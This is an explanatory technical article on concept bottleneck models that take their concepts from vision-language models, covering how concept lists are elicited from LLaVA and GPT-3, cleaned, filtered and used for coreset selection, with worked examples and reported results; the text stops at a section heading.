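# Concept bottleneck models with concepts from vision-language models: eliciting, cleaning and comparing class attributes

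## Concept bottleneck models and the sources of their concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an input, usually an image, on each concept in its concept set, a list of short human-readable descriptions such as "striped fur" or "hooked beak". It then predicts the class using only those scores. The second step is normally a weighted sum, so a person can see how much each concept contributed to a prediction and can overwrite a score that looks wrong. An ordinary image classifier allows neither because its intermediate values are unnamed numbers.

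A concept bottleneck model's explanations can be no better than its concept set. People wrote the early sets by hand. Many later sets come from a language model that is given a class name and lists the class's typical attributes, and some come from models that accept images as well as text. Generating concepts this way takes far less work, but the raw answers contain repetitions, vague phrases and features that can't be seen in a photograph. It is also unclear whether using a bigger model or giving the model the actual images improves the answers.

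### The original design and its human labels

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though attribute-based recognisers of faces and animals already existed in 2009. They wrote the classifier as f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to k concept scores and f maps those scores to a class or a grade.

Any neural network has inner layers, and shrinking one of them to k units does not give the units a meaning. Koh and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training drives down. Besides the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, the loss now grew whenever unit j differed from a person's label for concept j. In the version that trains both steps together, the total is

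L = L_class + λ · Σⱼ L_concept,j

where λ sets how heavily the concepts count. Only the second term ties a unit to "bone spur" rather than to some convenient mixture of features, and computing it takes concept labels for the training images. (At test time the model needs none.) One control run makes the dependence plain. With λ at 0.01 on a task of grading x-rays, the units drifted so far from the labelled concepts that replacing the scores with the true values slightly raised the error. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, put it more generally: without concept labels, a CBM can learn concepts that do not match the human ones at all.

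Such labels are expensive and messy, and they don't all come from experts. The x-ray task used 36,369 images of knees, for which radiologists had recorded 18 signs of arthritis. Koh and colleagues kept 10 of these and dropped the eight that were each absent from at least 95% of the training images. Their second task was to name the species in 11,788 bird photographs from CUB, a dataset of 200 species. Crowdworkers rather than birders had labelled the photographs for 312 attributes, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled such disagreements by majority vote within each species. For example, they labelled every crow as having black wings if more than half of the crows had that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

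With these labels, the bottleneck caused little loss of accuracy. The jointly trained CBM misnamed 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and did slightly better than that network on knee grading. Correcting the predicted concepts brought a larger benefit. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee scores with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The test used recorded labels in place of a live user, so the gain assumes a user as reliable as the dataset.

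### Replacing the labels with CLIP

Few datasets come with concept labels, but CLIP makes it possible to score images for concepts without them. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors (embeddings) in one space, where an image and a text that belong together get vectors that point in similar directions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones. The similarity between a photograph and the words "striped fur" can then serve as the photograph's score for that concept.

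*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) compares two ways of representing a concept. The older method takes 50 pairs of images for each concept, one image with the concept and one without, and fits a linear boundary between their embeddings. The direction across the boundary represents the concept. The newer method embeds the concept's text. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 52.0% with the older method to 60.0% with the newer one. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings without concepts, reached 70.1%. The text embeddings may not account for the whole gain, because the concept set also changed and grew from 170 entries to 527.

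The whole classifier now fits on one line. Let v be the image embedding, a vector of d numbers. Let E be a matrix with one row per concept, each row holding the CLIP embedding of that concept's text. Let W be a matrix of weights with one row per class and one column per concept. Then

logits = W E v

The product E v is the list of concept scores. W turns these scores into logits, the raw class scores, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit. CLIP provides v and E, so only W has to be trained, and class labels are enough to train it.

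*Model-agnostic Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (Mehra, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses this plain form, but to select a small but sufficient part of a training set rather than to explain predictions. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), whose method is called LaBo, first passes W through a softmax. This makes every weight positive, so a high concept score can never lower a class's score. In both cases, W E is a single matrix. Once the concept set contains as many independent directions as v has dimensions, the plain form can reproduce any linear probe, which is why even random words can yield an accurate classifier.

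To illustrate the formula, suppose a classifier must choose between tiger and lion for an image of a tiger in poor light. The image's embedding is v = (0.8, 0.6). The numbers in this example are invented, and real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions rather than two.

| Concept | Row of E | Score (E v) | Weight for tiger | Weight for lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped fur | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 2 | −1 |
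| shaggy mane | (0, 1) | 0.60 | −1 | 2 |
| orange coat | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 |

The logit for tiger is 2 × 0.28 − 0.60 + 0.80 = 0.76. For lion it is −0.28 + 2 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.32, so the classifier predicts "lion". The table shows that this happens because the score for stripes is low and the fur around the animal's cheeks has scored as a mane. A user who can see the stripes raises the first score to 0.90. The logits become 1.80 − 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.00 for tiger and −0.90 + 1.20 + 0.40 = 0.70 for lion, so the prediction changes to "tiger". Any stripes score above about 0.47 would have been enough. The correction applies only to this image and leaves E and W unchanged.

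The reason for choosing 0.90 is unclear, since no similarity value naturally means "present". Koh and colleagues had the same problem with their bird classifier, whose concept scores had no fixed scale. They set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. The same rule would work for CLIP scores.

CLIP's scores also contain errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable on specialised concepts such as "blue whitish veil", a sign that dermatologists look for in melanoma. Some methods, including the one in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), use CLIP's scores as training labels for a concept layer on top of another image network. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) analysed this arrangement in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck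 Models* and concluded that random mistakes in the labels can cancel out, while systematic ones, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together, end up in the learned concepts. Class accuracy may not fall when this happens, so it is not a reliable way to detect these errors.

### Models that score and models that write

CLIP can rank texts it is given but cannot write its own. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict captions word by word, but it learned to recognise objects too slowly for the computing power it used, so they switched to the easier task of matching images with captions.

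A generative vision-language model takes text and, optionally, images, and produces text. The most important one below is LLaVA, an open-source assistant. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna through a small projection layer, which converts image features into inputs that Vicuna can process alongside words. The shared image encoder may be one reason CLIP and LLaVA are both called vision-language models.

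Papers use "VLM" for different kinds of models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) has a table showing the "VLM" that each of several CBMs uses, and the column lists CLIP, LLaVA and Grounding DINO, a detector that locates objects named in a text. Mehra and colleagues use the abbreviation for models that one can prompt for concepts and, a few sentences later, for CLIP. Readers who see "concepts from a VLM" therefore have to check whether the model wrote the concepts or only scored them.

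A generator can also score concepts, so the division is between jobs as much as between models. Debole and colleagues built a baseline in which a small LLaVA model judged whether each concept was present in every training image. Their bird data has about 4,800 training images and 112 concepts, which requires more than half a million judgements. CLIP computes one embedding per image and one per concept, then multiplies them to get the scores. This difference in computation helps explain the usual pairing, in which a generator writes the concept set and CLIP scores it. Mehra and colleagues use LLaVA and CLIP in this way. However, even a sensible description from the generator is useless in the bottleneck if CLIP's similarities do not track whether images match it.

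### Where the concepts come from

Human experts were the original source of concepts, and are still the natural one in fields such as radiology that have an agreed vocabulary. A text-only language model can replace them. Oikarinen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, while Yang and colleagues collected 500 GPT-3 sentences per class and cut them into shorter phrases. Mehra and colleagues used a generative vision-language model instead, giving LLaVA the class names and asking for attributes. Other methods take concepts from a fixed vocabulary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up their classes in ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts (a cat has whiskers), and SpLiCE describes each image with a few words from a large list. In learned dictionaries, an algorithm first finds recurring directions in the image embeddings, which are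 named afterwards.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, sort concept sources into top-down ones, which fix the concepts before training, and bottom-up ones, which extract them from images. They favour top-down sources because a specialist can then choose the concepts, including contextual ones that no image region contains. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) makes the opposite case, because a language model that has seen neither the training data nor the image encoder may propose distinctions that the data do not contain or that the encoder cannot make. Both arguments are sound, but they conflict because the concepts an expert cares about are often not the ones CLIP can score.

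### What a good concept set looks like

Researchers want much the same properties in concepts from all these sources. A concept should be visible, so "black and white stripes" qualifies and "native to Africa" does not. Debole and colleagues note that popular models have included non-visual and irrelevant concepts, which affected their predictions. The scoring model should also be able to recognise the concept. A dermatologist can see a blue whitish veil, for example, but the model may not recognise it. Finally, no two concepts in the set should mean the same thing. If "striped fur" and "fur with stripes" both appear, training can split one weight between them in any proportion, and the user can't tell from either weight how much stripes matter.

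A readable explanation needs short, clear concepts, and few of them. A class that draws on hundreds of weighted phrases has no usable explanation, even if each phrase is plain. Oikarinen and colleagues limited their models to between 25 and 35 nonzero weights per class. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares methods under a much tighter limit of five effective concepts, and its own model averages 71.08% accuracy over four benchmarks under that limit.

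Practice has changed most on specificity. A concept that fits every class, such as "has four legs" among mammals, does not help tell the classes apart, so Yang and colleagues prefer concepts whose CLIP similarity concentrates on a few classes. Mehra and colleagues go further and keep only concepts that LLaVA lists for a single class. Koh and colleagues did nearly the reverse, discarding every bird attribute shared by fewer than ten species. In one experiment, they pasted each species onto its own type of background and then shuffled the backgrounds at test time. The CBMs misclassified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the standard network. Koh and colleagues attributed the difference to each concept having occurred with many species and therefore many backgrounds. A concept that belongs to only one class lacks this protection and is almost a second name for the class.

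As a concept, a class name is visible, short, easy for CLIP to recognise and as specific as a description can be, but a bottleneck that contains the answer does not explain the prediction. Yang and colleagues therefore remove class names from their concepts, and Oikarinen and colleagues delete any concept that resembles one. Mehra and colleagues keep class names, giving each class in their bottleneck its own name plus a handful of attributes from LLaVA. This may do no harm when ranking training images by difficulty, but a high score on "tiger" does not help a user who wants to know why a photograph was classified as a tiger.

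## Asking LLaVA for the distinct attributes of each class

Training an image classifier takes a lot of compute, and many of the training images add little. Mehra and colleagues at Dolby Laboratories therefore wanted a coreset, a small part of the training set on which a model learns nearly as much as it would from the whole. Many of the best existing methods choose a coreset by first training the final model on all the data and recording which images it keeps getting wrong. This uses the compute that the coreset is meant to save, and it has to be repeated if the architecture changes. The team used a concept bottleneck in place of the final model because its linear layer trains in minutes. They got the concepts for it by asking LLaVA about each class.

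### The prompt

The prompt consists of "Can you give distinct attributes for", followed by the class name, and a formatting instruction, "Give the output separated by a comma in the line". LLaVA receives it once per class, so 100 times for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 times for ImageNet. Each answer takes about three seconds on one data-centre GPU, so CIFAR-100 takes about five minutes.

The standard method of Mehra and colleagues gives LLaVA only text and doesn't use its image encoder, though they also tried prompts with images, some of which took far more computation. The answer for "tiger" depends on what LLaVA learned about that word in training, so it would be the same for any other dataset with a "tiger" class. The pictures in CIFAR-100 are only 32 pixels on each side, so every tiger in the dataset may have long whiskers that can't be seen in any of the pictures. A class name can also be ambiguous.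 CIFAR-100 has classes called "mouse" and "keyboard", and LLaVA can't determine from the word "mouse" alone that the photographs show the animal.

The word "distinct" gives LLaVA limited guidance because the prompt names only one class, not the other 99. "Bushy tail" distinguishes a fox from a bridge but not from a squirrel. The prompt also omits the word "visual", which Mehra and colleagues included when they asked LLaVA to describe individual training images, so answers such as "nocturnal" or "endangered" would satisfy the request.

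They were more explicit with two specialised datasets. For AffectNet, a collection of photographed faces in eight emotion categories, they asked LLaVA which facial features distinguish an emotion from the others, and directed it to the eyes, nose, lips, eyebrows and mouth. For happiness, the answer included "smiling lips" but also "wide open eyes", which would suit surprise or fear just as well. For images of blood cells, they asked a GPT model instead and told it to consider size, shape, the nucleus and the granules in the cytoplasm. The ten concepts for platelets include both "No nucleus" and "Lacks chromatin", although the nucleus contains the chromatin, and both "Irregular shape" and "Oval to round shape". These answers stay on topic, but some still overlap or conflict. It is hard to judge how much the fuller wording helped because the dataset changed along with the prompt.

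### Cleaning the answers

LLaVA's answers often didn't follow the format. Mehra and colleagues found duplicate entries, misplaced commas and braces, and sometimes a detailed explanation before the list. They repaired the answers with a short script that used regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text to delete or replace.

An invented answer for "tiger" shows the faults together:

> Sure! Tigers are large cats, and here are some of their attributes: {orange coat, black stripes, long tail, Orange coat, white belly}, sharp claws, black stripes.

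Four steps are enough to clean it.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete everything up to the first colon | {orange coat, black stripes, long tail, Orange coat, white belly}, sharp claws, black stripes. |
| Delete braces and full stops | orange coat, black stripes, long tail, Orange coat, white belly, sharp claws, black stripes |
| Split at the commas and drop empty pieces | orange coat / black stripes / long tail / Orange coat / white belly / sharp claws / black stripes |
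| Change to lower case and drop repeats | orange coat / black stripes / long tail / white belly / sharp claws |

The script has to remove the opening explanation before it splits the text at commas, or "Sure! Tigers are large cats" would become a concept. The pattern for the first step could be `^[^:]*:`, which matches everything from the start of the answer through the first colon. It works here, but it would fail on an explanation that ended in a full stop. It would also damage a nearly clean answer, reducing "four legs, coat: orange" to "orange". Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the cleaned lists, whatever patterns the script uses.

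A stricter prompt can prevent some of this. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (2026), which describes a bottleneck based on object parts, uses a prompt that requires short nouns and adds "Do not use sentences or explanations". The prompt also includes an example that lists the parts of a bird one per line, then ends with the opening words of the next answer and a hyphen. The model only has to continue the list, so it is less likely to write a preamble.

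The four steps above tidy the format of the concepts but don't check their meaning, so they would keep "endangered", as well as both "stripes" and "black stripes". Later methods and some earlier ones compare the meanings of concepts to catch such cases. Mehra and colleagues' method relies mainly on a simpler rule about which classes share a concept.

### Choosing k concepts for each class

The bottleneck gives every class the same number of concepts, k. One is the class name, and the other k − 1 are attributes that LLaVA listed for that class and for no other. Mehra and colleagues call such attributes discriminative. If A_c is the cleaned list for class c, its discriminative attributes are

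D_c = A_c minus every attribute that also appears in the list of another class

With C classes and k attributes per class, the concept set has C × k entries. The team chose k = 5, which gives 500 concepts for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

Suppose a dataset has only three classes, with these invented lists:

| Class | Cleaned list | Discriminative attributes |
|---|---|---|
| tiger | orange coat, black stripes, long tail, white belly, sharp claws | orange coat, black stripes, white belly |
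| lion | tawny coat, shaggy mane, long tail, sharp claws | tawny coat, shaggy mane |
| zebra | black and white stripes, short mane, long tail, hooves | black and white stripes, short mane, hooves |

"Long tail" disappears because all three lists contain it, and "sharp claws" because two do. With k = 3, the tiger's concepts could be "tiger", "orange coat" and "black stripes".

The example also shows a weakness in comparing attributes by their wording. Zebras have black stripes too, but the rule keeps "black stripes" because the zebra list words the same feature differently. Whether an attribute counts as discriminative therefore depends on LLaVA's phrasing, which is only loosely tied to how the animals look. A clumsy or unusual phrase is more likely to be unique than a plain one. The result also depends on which other classes are in the dataset. Adding horses would probably remove "hooves"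 from the zebra's discriminative attributes. In a dataset with a thousand classes, many of them dog breeds, few short, ordinary attributes can be unique to one list.

Mehra and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that language models can produce noisy concepts that fail to separate classes, such as "blue", which fits several ImageNet classes and leads to poor similarity scores. Their rule removes "blue" if LLaVA lists it for two classes, but keeps it as a discriminative concept if LLaVA lists it only for the jay. CLIP may then give a high score to any photograph with a clear sky. The rule cannot detect this because it uses only the lists. The team suggests using the scoring results to improve the prompt, but leaves that to future work.

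### From concepts to a coreset

Once CLIP has scored the training images on the concept set, Mehra and colleagues train the linear layer for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). On ImageNet this takes about 800 seconds. Training a standard image network, ResNet-34, on the full data takes roughly four to eight hours.

They use the linear layer to find out how difficult each image is. The measure is the margin, which is the score of the image's labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means that the layer predicts the label, and a negative one means that it prefers another class. Write z_c(x, t) for the score that image x receives for class c at epoch t, y for the image's label and T for the number of epochs. The image's overall score is its average margin:

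s(x) = (1/T) · Σₜ [ z_y(x, t) − max_{c ≠ y} z_c(x, t) ]

A high s(x) marks an easy image and a low s(x) a difficult one. Averaging over the epochs reflects how long the layer took to fit an image, which the final margin alone doesn't show. For example, over four epochs, one tiger photograph might have margins of 0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.0, and another −1.0, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The layer classifies both correctly by the end, but their averages are 1.5 and −0.2 because it took longer to fit the second photograph, which might show a tiger half hidden by grass or have the wrong label.

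Researchers already used the same average, called AUM, but computed it on the final network during a full training run, so only the source of the margin is new.

Mehra and colleagues use an existing sampling method that first discards the most difficult images, many of which may have wrong labels, and then draws from the whole remaining range of difficulty. They chose it because keeping only the most difficult images works poorly. With 90% of CIFAR-100 removed, a baseline that keeps the images about which a trained network is most uncertain reaches 28.96% accuracy, compared with 44.76% for a random subset.

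For CIFAR-100 with 90% removed, the procedure starts with 50,000 training images and has to keep 5,000. It discards the 25,000 with the lowest scores. It then divides the rest into bins by score and shares the 5,000 places among the bins as evenly as their sizes allow, starting with the smallest bin. If there were three bins holding 1,000, 8,000 and 16,000 images, an even share would be 1,666 places each. The smallest bin cannot fill its share, so all 1,000 of its images go in, and the other two bins supply 2,000 each, drawn at random. (The bin sizes are invented.)

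The fraction to discard at the start came from earlier papers, in which researchers had found good values by training the final network with several settings. Mehra and colleagues correctly describe their score as independent of the final network, but the full selection procedure still benefits from that earlier tuning.

The method clearly beats random choice when little data remains. With 90% of the data removed, a network trained on the coreset reaches 84.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 79.08% for a random subset. The figures are 51.85% and 44.76% on CIFAR-100, and 55.92% and 51.29% on ImageNet. AUM does better on all three, at 86.08%, 55.03% and 57.36%, but needs the full training run. When only 30% is removed, the choice of images matters much less, and the method's advantage over random choice on CIFAR-100 falls to 1.4 points.

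Results on the specialised datasets differ. On the faces, with 90% removed, the coreset raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.347 to 0.450. On the blood cells, it raised accuracy only from 86.50% to 87.44%, with a spread of 1.46 points, and with lighter pruning it did slightly worse than random selection. Mehra and colleagues suspect that CLIP lacks the medical vocabulary. That would fit the weakness Yuksekgonul and colleagues found with dermatologists' terms, and a better prompt to the generator would not fix it.

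Speed is one of the method's main advantages. Mehra and colleagues report that finding a coreset takes under two minutes for CIFAR and about 30 minutes for ImageNet. These times appear to exclude prompting LLaVA, which alone takes five minutes for CIFAR-100. At three seconds per class, prompting would add about 50 minutes for ImageNet on one GPU. That is still short compared with a training run of several hours, and a concept set only needs to be generated once.

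### How many concepts a class needs

Mehra and colleagues varied both k and how they picked the concepts, using CIFAR-100 with 90% of the data removed, where the choice of images makes a large difference. Each figure below is the test accuracy of a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained on the resulting coreset, with ± showing the spread. Choosing the images at random, without using concepts, gives 44.76 ± 1.58.

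| Concepts per class (k) | Discriminative concepts | Concepts picked at random from LLaVA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.42 ± 0.18 | 48.78 ± 0.96 |
| 5 | 51.58 ± 0.51 | 50.15 ± 1.64 |
| 10 | 51.22 ± 0.72 | 50.39 ± 0.72 |

With discriminative concepts, accuracy barely changes with the number of concepts per class. Going from one concept to five adds 0.16 points, less than a third of the spread at k = 5, and going from five to ten lowers accuracy by 0.36 points. Mehra and colleagues chose k = 5 as the best setting and concluded that comparing an image with several concepts helps. Using five concepts per class does no harm, but the differences are too small to show a benefit.

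Elsewhere the team reports 51.85 ± 0.51 for what seems to be the same configuration, CIFAR-100 with five discriminative attributes per class. One of the two averages may be a typo, since they differ only in the order of their last two digits and have the same spread. If 51.85 is correct, the lead of five concepts over one grows to 0.43 points, which is still within the spread.

The interpretation depends on what the single concept was. The stated recipe gives each class its own name plus k − 1 attributes. If that holds at k = 1, the concept is the class name, which alone does almost as well as the name with four or nine attributes from LLaVA. This is an inference from the recipe, but another result makes it plausible. For a version of the method that needs no labels, Mehra and colleagues had CLIP assign each training image to the class name it matched best, and 87.28% of the CIFAR-100 assignments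 were correct. Similarities to the 100 class names therefore carry most of the information needed to tell the classes apart. An image that CLIP matches poorly to its class name is likely to get a low margin whether or not "orange coat" is in the concept set.

The recipe may instead not apply at k = 1. If so, the single concept was an attribute that LLaVA had listed for that class alone, and one good attribute per class would be enough. On both readings, the additional attributes made no measurable difference to the coreset.

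The randomly picked concepts do worse at every k, by 2.64 points at k = 1, 1.43 at k = 5 and 0.83 at k = 10. Only the difference at k = 1 is clearly larger than the spreads. Some or all of the advantage may come from including the class name rather than from the uniqueness rule. If both columns had started with the class name, they would have used the same concepts at k = 1 and could have differed by 2.64 points only by chance. The random picks therefore probably lacked a guaranteed class name. A fair test of uniqueness would include the name in both columns or in neither.

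Unsurprisingly, the difference shrinks as k grows. LLaVA's answers are short, so ten random picks will usually include most of a class's unique attributes. A linear layer can also make up for poor concepts when it has enough of them to combine.

Even the weakest setting, one randomly picked attribute per class, beats a random subset by four points. With this setting, a tiger might be described only by "long tail". The sampling method may explain part of this result. It discards the lower-scoring half of the images before sampling, so a score can help even if it only roughly separates easy images from difficult ones. Ranking the images by the margins of a linear probe, without using concepts, would show how much of the gain comes from the concepts.

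### Coreset accuracy and the quality of a bottleneck

The percentages in the k experiment are accuracies of a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary pixels, not of a concept bottleneck model (CBM). The concept set affects the ResNet-18 only by changing which 5,000 images it trains on. Two CBMs could differ widely in accuracy and still sort the images into nearly the same bins, in which case their coresets would be equally good. The table therefore doesn't show whether one concept per class is enough to classify images with a CBM.

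The figures also don't depend on whether the concepts are readable. Replacing every concept with a meaningless string that had the same CLIP scores would leave the margins and the coreset unchanged.

Mehra and colleagues offer some evidence that people can make sense of the scores. They show the highest- and lowest-scoring images of several classes, and the low-scoring ones look odd. Some of the low-scoring images in the class "boy" show babies, which have their own class in CIFAR-100, and some of the low-scoring cats look like dogs. To explain these cases, the team gave LLaVA each image with its label and asked for attributes. For low-scoring images of airplanes, the attributes it gave fitted ships better, and for low-scoring bridges they fitted castles. However, the attributes shown beside the pictures come from this separate round of prompting. They are not the concepts in the bottleneck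 and had no effect on the scores.

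## Filtering a raw concept list: Label-Free CBM, LaBo and later methods

Mehra and colleagues' script fixes the commas and braces in LLaVA's answers, but a correctly formatted concept can still be a poor one. Five problems with concepts' meanings are common.

A concept can contain the class name or a synonym for it, such as "a car", which GPT-3 generated for the automobile class. Two concepts can be near-synonyms, like "the ocean" and "the sea". One phrase can combine several attributes. CLIP gives "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" a single score, so nobody can tell whether the whiskers or the ears raised it. A concept can also describe a fact that no photograph shows, such as "first flown in 1985" for a Gulfstream jet. A visible attribute may also be missing from the dataset, such as "a coffee mug", which GPT-3 generated for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

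Most current remedies go back to two methods, Label-Free CBM from Oikarinen and colleagues and LaBo from Yang and colleagues.

| Fault | Label-Free CBM | LaBo |
|---|---|---|
| Class name in the concept | Deletes concepts whose text embedding is close to that of a class name | Replaces the name with a broader word or deletes the concept |
| Near-synonyms | Deletes one of two concepts with very similar embeddings | Can favour varied concepts during selection |
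| Several attributes in one phrase | Deletes phrases of more than 30 characters | Splits sentences with a trained model |
| Non-visual fact | No dedicated filter | No dedicated filter, but the prompts ask about appearance |
| Attribute absent from the images | Deletes concepts that get low CLIP scores or that the concept layer fails to learn | Prefers concepts that CLIP matches to few classes, which removes some |

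### The five filters of Label-Free CBM

Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses (broader categories). They included two worked examples in each prompt, ran it twice and pooled the answers. This gave 177 raw concepts for CIFAR-10 and 9,087 for ImageNet. The coffee mug probably came from the request for things seen around the class.

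The filters then run in a fixed order. The first deletes long phrases. The next two compare text embeddings, using a combination of CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder. One deletes concepts that are too close to a class name, and the other deletes concepts that are too close to one already in the set. The fourth finds the five training images with the highest CLIP scores for a concept and deletes the concept if the average of those scores is too low. The cutoff is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for the CUB birds and 0.28 for ImageNet. It is lower for CIFAR because CLIP gives lower scores to its small images.

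The last filter checks the concept layer that Label-Free CBM trains to imitate CLIP's scores. After training, Oikarinen and colleagues compare each unit's outputs on validation images with CLIP's scores for the same images. They standardise both lists, cube every value to give the highest-scoring images the most influence, and take the cosine similarity. They delete any unit with a similarity below 0.45 because it has not learned its concept. This filter does not apply to bottlenecks that use CLIP's scores directly, because they have no trained concept layer.

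On CIFAR-10 the filters had these effects:

| Filter | Deletes a concept if | Examples deleted | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | white spots on the fur (in some cases) | 174 |
| Similarity to a class name | similarity exceeds 0.85 | a car, a plane, animal, truck driver | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept | similarity exceeds 0.9 | the ocean, 4 wheels, a strong engine | 154 |
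| Presence in the training images | the top-five average is below 0.25 | a mechanic, passengers, long legs | 147 |
| Failure to be learned | similarity to CLIP's scores is below 0.45 | a coffee mug, a house, a wheel | 142 |

Some of these deletions are odd. The class-name filter removed "animal", one of the superclasses GPT-3 had to supply, for being too close to "dog". The presence filter removed "long legs" from the concept list for a dataset full of deer and horses. This filter measures whether CLIP responds to a phrase, so it can't distinguish an absent attribute from one that CLIP fails to detect in a blurry picture. Either is a good reason to leave the concept out of a bottleneck that depends on CLIP. The length filter is cruder, because deleting the phrase about feline features also removes whiskers from the list unless another answer included them.

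Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect of each filter by switching it off and retraining.

| Filter switched off | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.26% | 142 | 71.89% | 4,380 |
| Length | 86.55% | 146 | 71.88% | 5,347 |
| Similarity to a class name | 86.74% | 148 | 71.93% | 4,671 |
| Similarity to another concept | 86.42% | 151 | 70.90% | 6,515 |
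| Presence in the training images | 86.41% | 147 | 71.92% | 4,478 |
| Failure to be learned | 86.33% | 147 | 71.88% | 4,462 |
| All five | 86.56% | 177 | not trained | 9,087 |

Accuracy hardly depends on the filters. On CIFAR-10, the biggest change was a gain of 0.48 points from allowing class names as concepts. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by a point without the filter for near-synonyms, but that model was also less sparse than the others. The team suspects that the optimiser worked poorly with so many concepts. With no filters, the ImageNet model needed more memory than the team had.

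The filters also overlap. The class-name filter deleted ten CIFAR-10 concepts, but turning it off added only six to the final set. The near-synonym filter probably removed some of the others, since "a car", "car" and "cars" are close to one another and to "automobile".

Filtering lowered accuracy, but it changed the explanations much more. Without filters, the three largest weights for the automobile class belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", whereas with filters the largest belonged to four wheels and a steering wheel.

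### Splitting and selecting in LaBo

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3 five prompts per class, asking what it looks like and about its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. For specialised datasets they added the general category after the class name. Without the word "flower", GPT-3 described a bishop when asked about the flower "bishop of Llandaff". Collecting 500 sentences for one class took about five minutes and cost about $0.20, or roughly $200 for all of ImageNet.

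Full sentences make poor concepts because they often combine several attributes. The team annotated 500 sentences by hand and trained T5, a text-to-text language model, to extract the separate concepts. From "The hen is brown and has a white chest", it should produce "brown" and "white chest". Splitting keeps attributes that a length limit would delete, but the fragments can be too general, since "brown" no longer refers to a hen.

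Many extracted concepts still contained class names, which Yang and colleagues removed with two rules. If a class name appears word for word, the first rule replaces it with the general category, so "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". If all the words of a longer name appear in a different order, as in "a cake made of carrot", the second rule deletes the concept. These rules leave harmless phrases alone but miss synonyms, so they would keep "car" as a concept for "automobile". Label-Free CBM's embedding comparison removes "car" in this case, but it also deletes "truck driver".

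Removing the class names lowers accuracy only slightly. On five datasets with 16 training images per class, Yang and colleagues got between 0.03 and 1.79 points more when they left the names in. The drop can be much larger if the classifier has no trained weights and just averages the CLIP scores of each class's concepts. Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick (2024) tested this in *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* on five groups of five or six similar species. Accuracy averaged 29.6% with GPT-3's attributes attached to the species names and 21.7% with the attributes alone, while guessing would give about 19%. The test sets seem to have been tiny, perhaps ten images per species, but the attributes clearly carried little information without the names.

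LaBo then selects a fixed number of concepts for each class, usually 50. If S is the list of candidates for a class and C the selected part, the selection tries to maximise

F(C) = α · Σ_{c in C} D(c) + β · Σ_{s in S} max_{c in C} sim(s, c)

The first sum rewards concepts that discriminate between classes. To compute D(c), Yang and colleagues average the CLIP similarity between concept c and the training images of each class, then divide each average by the total over all classes. The resulting shares p add up to one, and D(c) = Σ p log p. With two classes, for example, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33 and equal shares give −0.69, so a concept that favours one class gets the higher value.

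The second sum rewards coverage. It adds up each candidate's similarity to the selected concept closest to it. Once "striped coat" is selected, adding "coat with stripes" barely raises the sum, but adding "long whiskers" raises it more because every candidate about whiskers gains a closer match.

The weights α and β set how much each goal counts, and the team tuned them for each dataset. For ImageNet the best β was 0 at every training-set size, so coverage had no effect on the selection and nothing stopped near-synonyms from being chosen together.

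Human judgements raise doubts about selecting concepts for how well they discriminate between classes. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP matched most closely to a concept and asked which ones the concept described. On nine of the ten datasets other than ImageNet, the share of matching images was higher without the selection step. It rose from 10.98% to 21.52% on food and from 8.08% to 29.93% on human actions. When the annotators instead saw images from the concept's own class, selection helped on five datasets and hurt on five. A phrase can evidently separate classes in CLIP's scores without describing the pictures. For example, LaBo's top three concepts for the horse class in CIFAR-10 include "large bed in the back for carrying cargo".

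### Sorting concepts by characteristic

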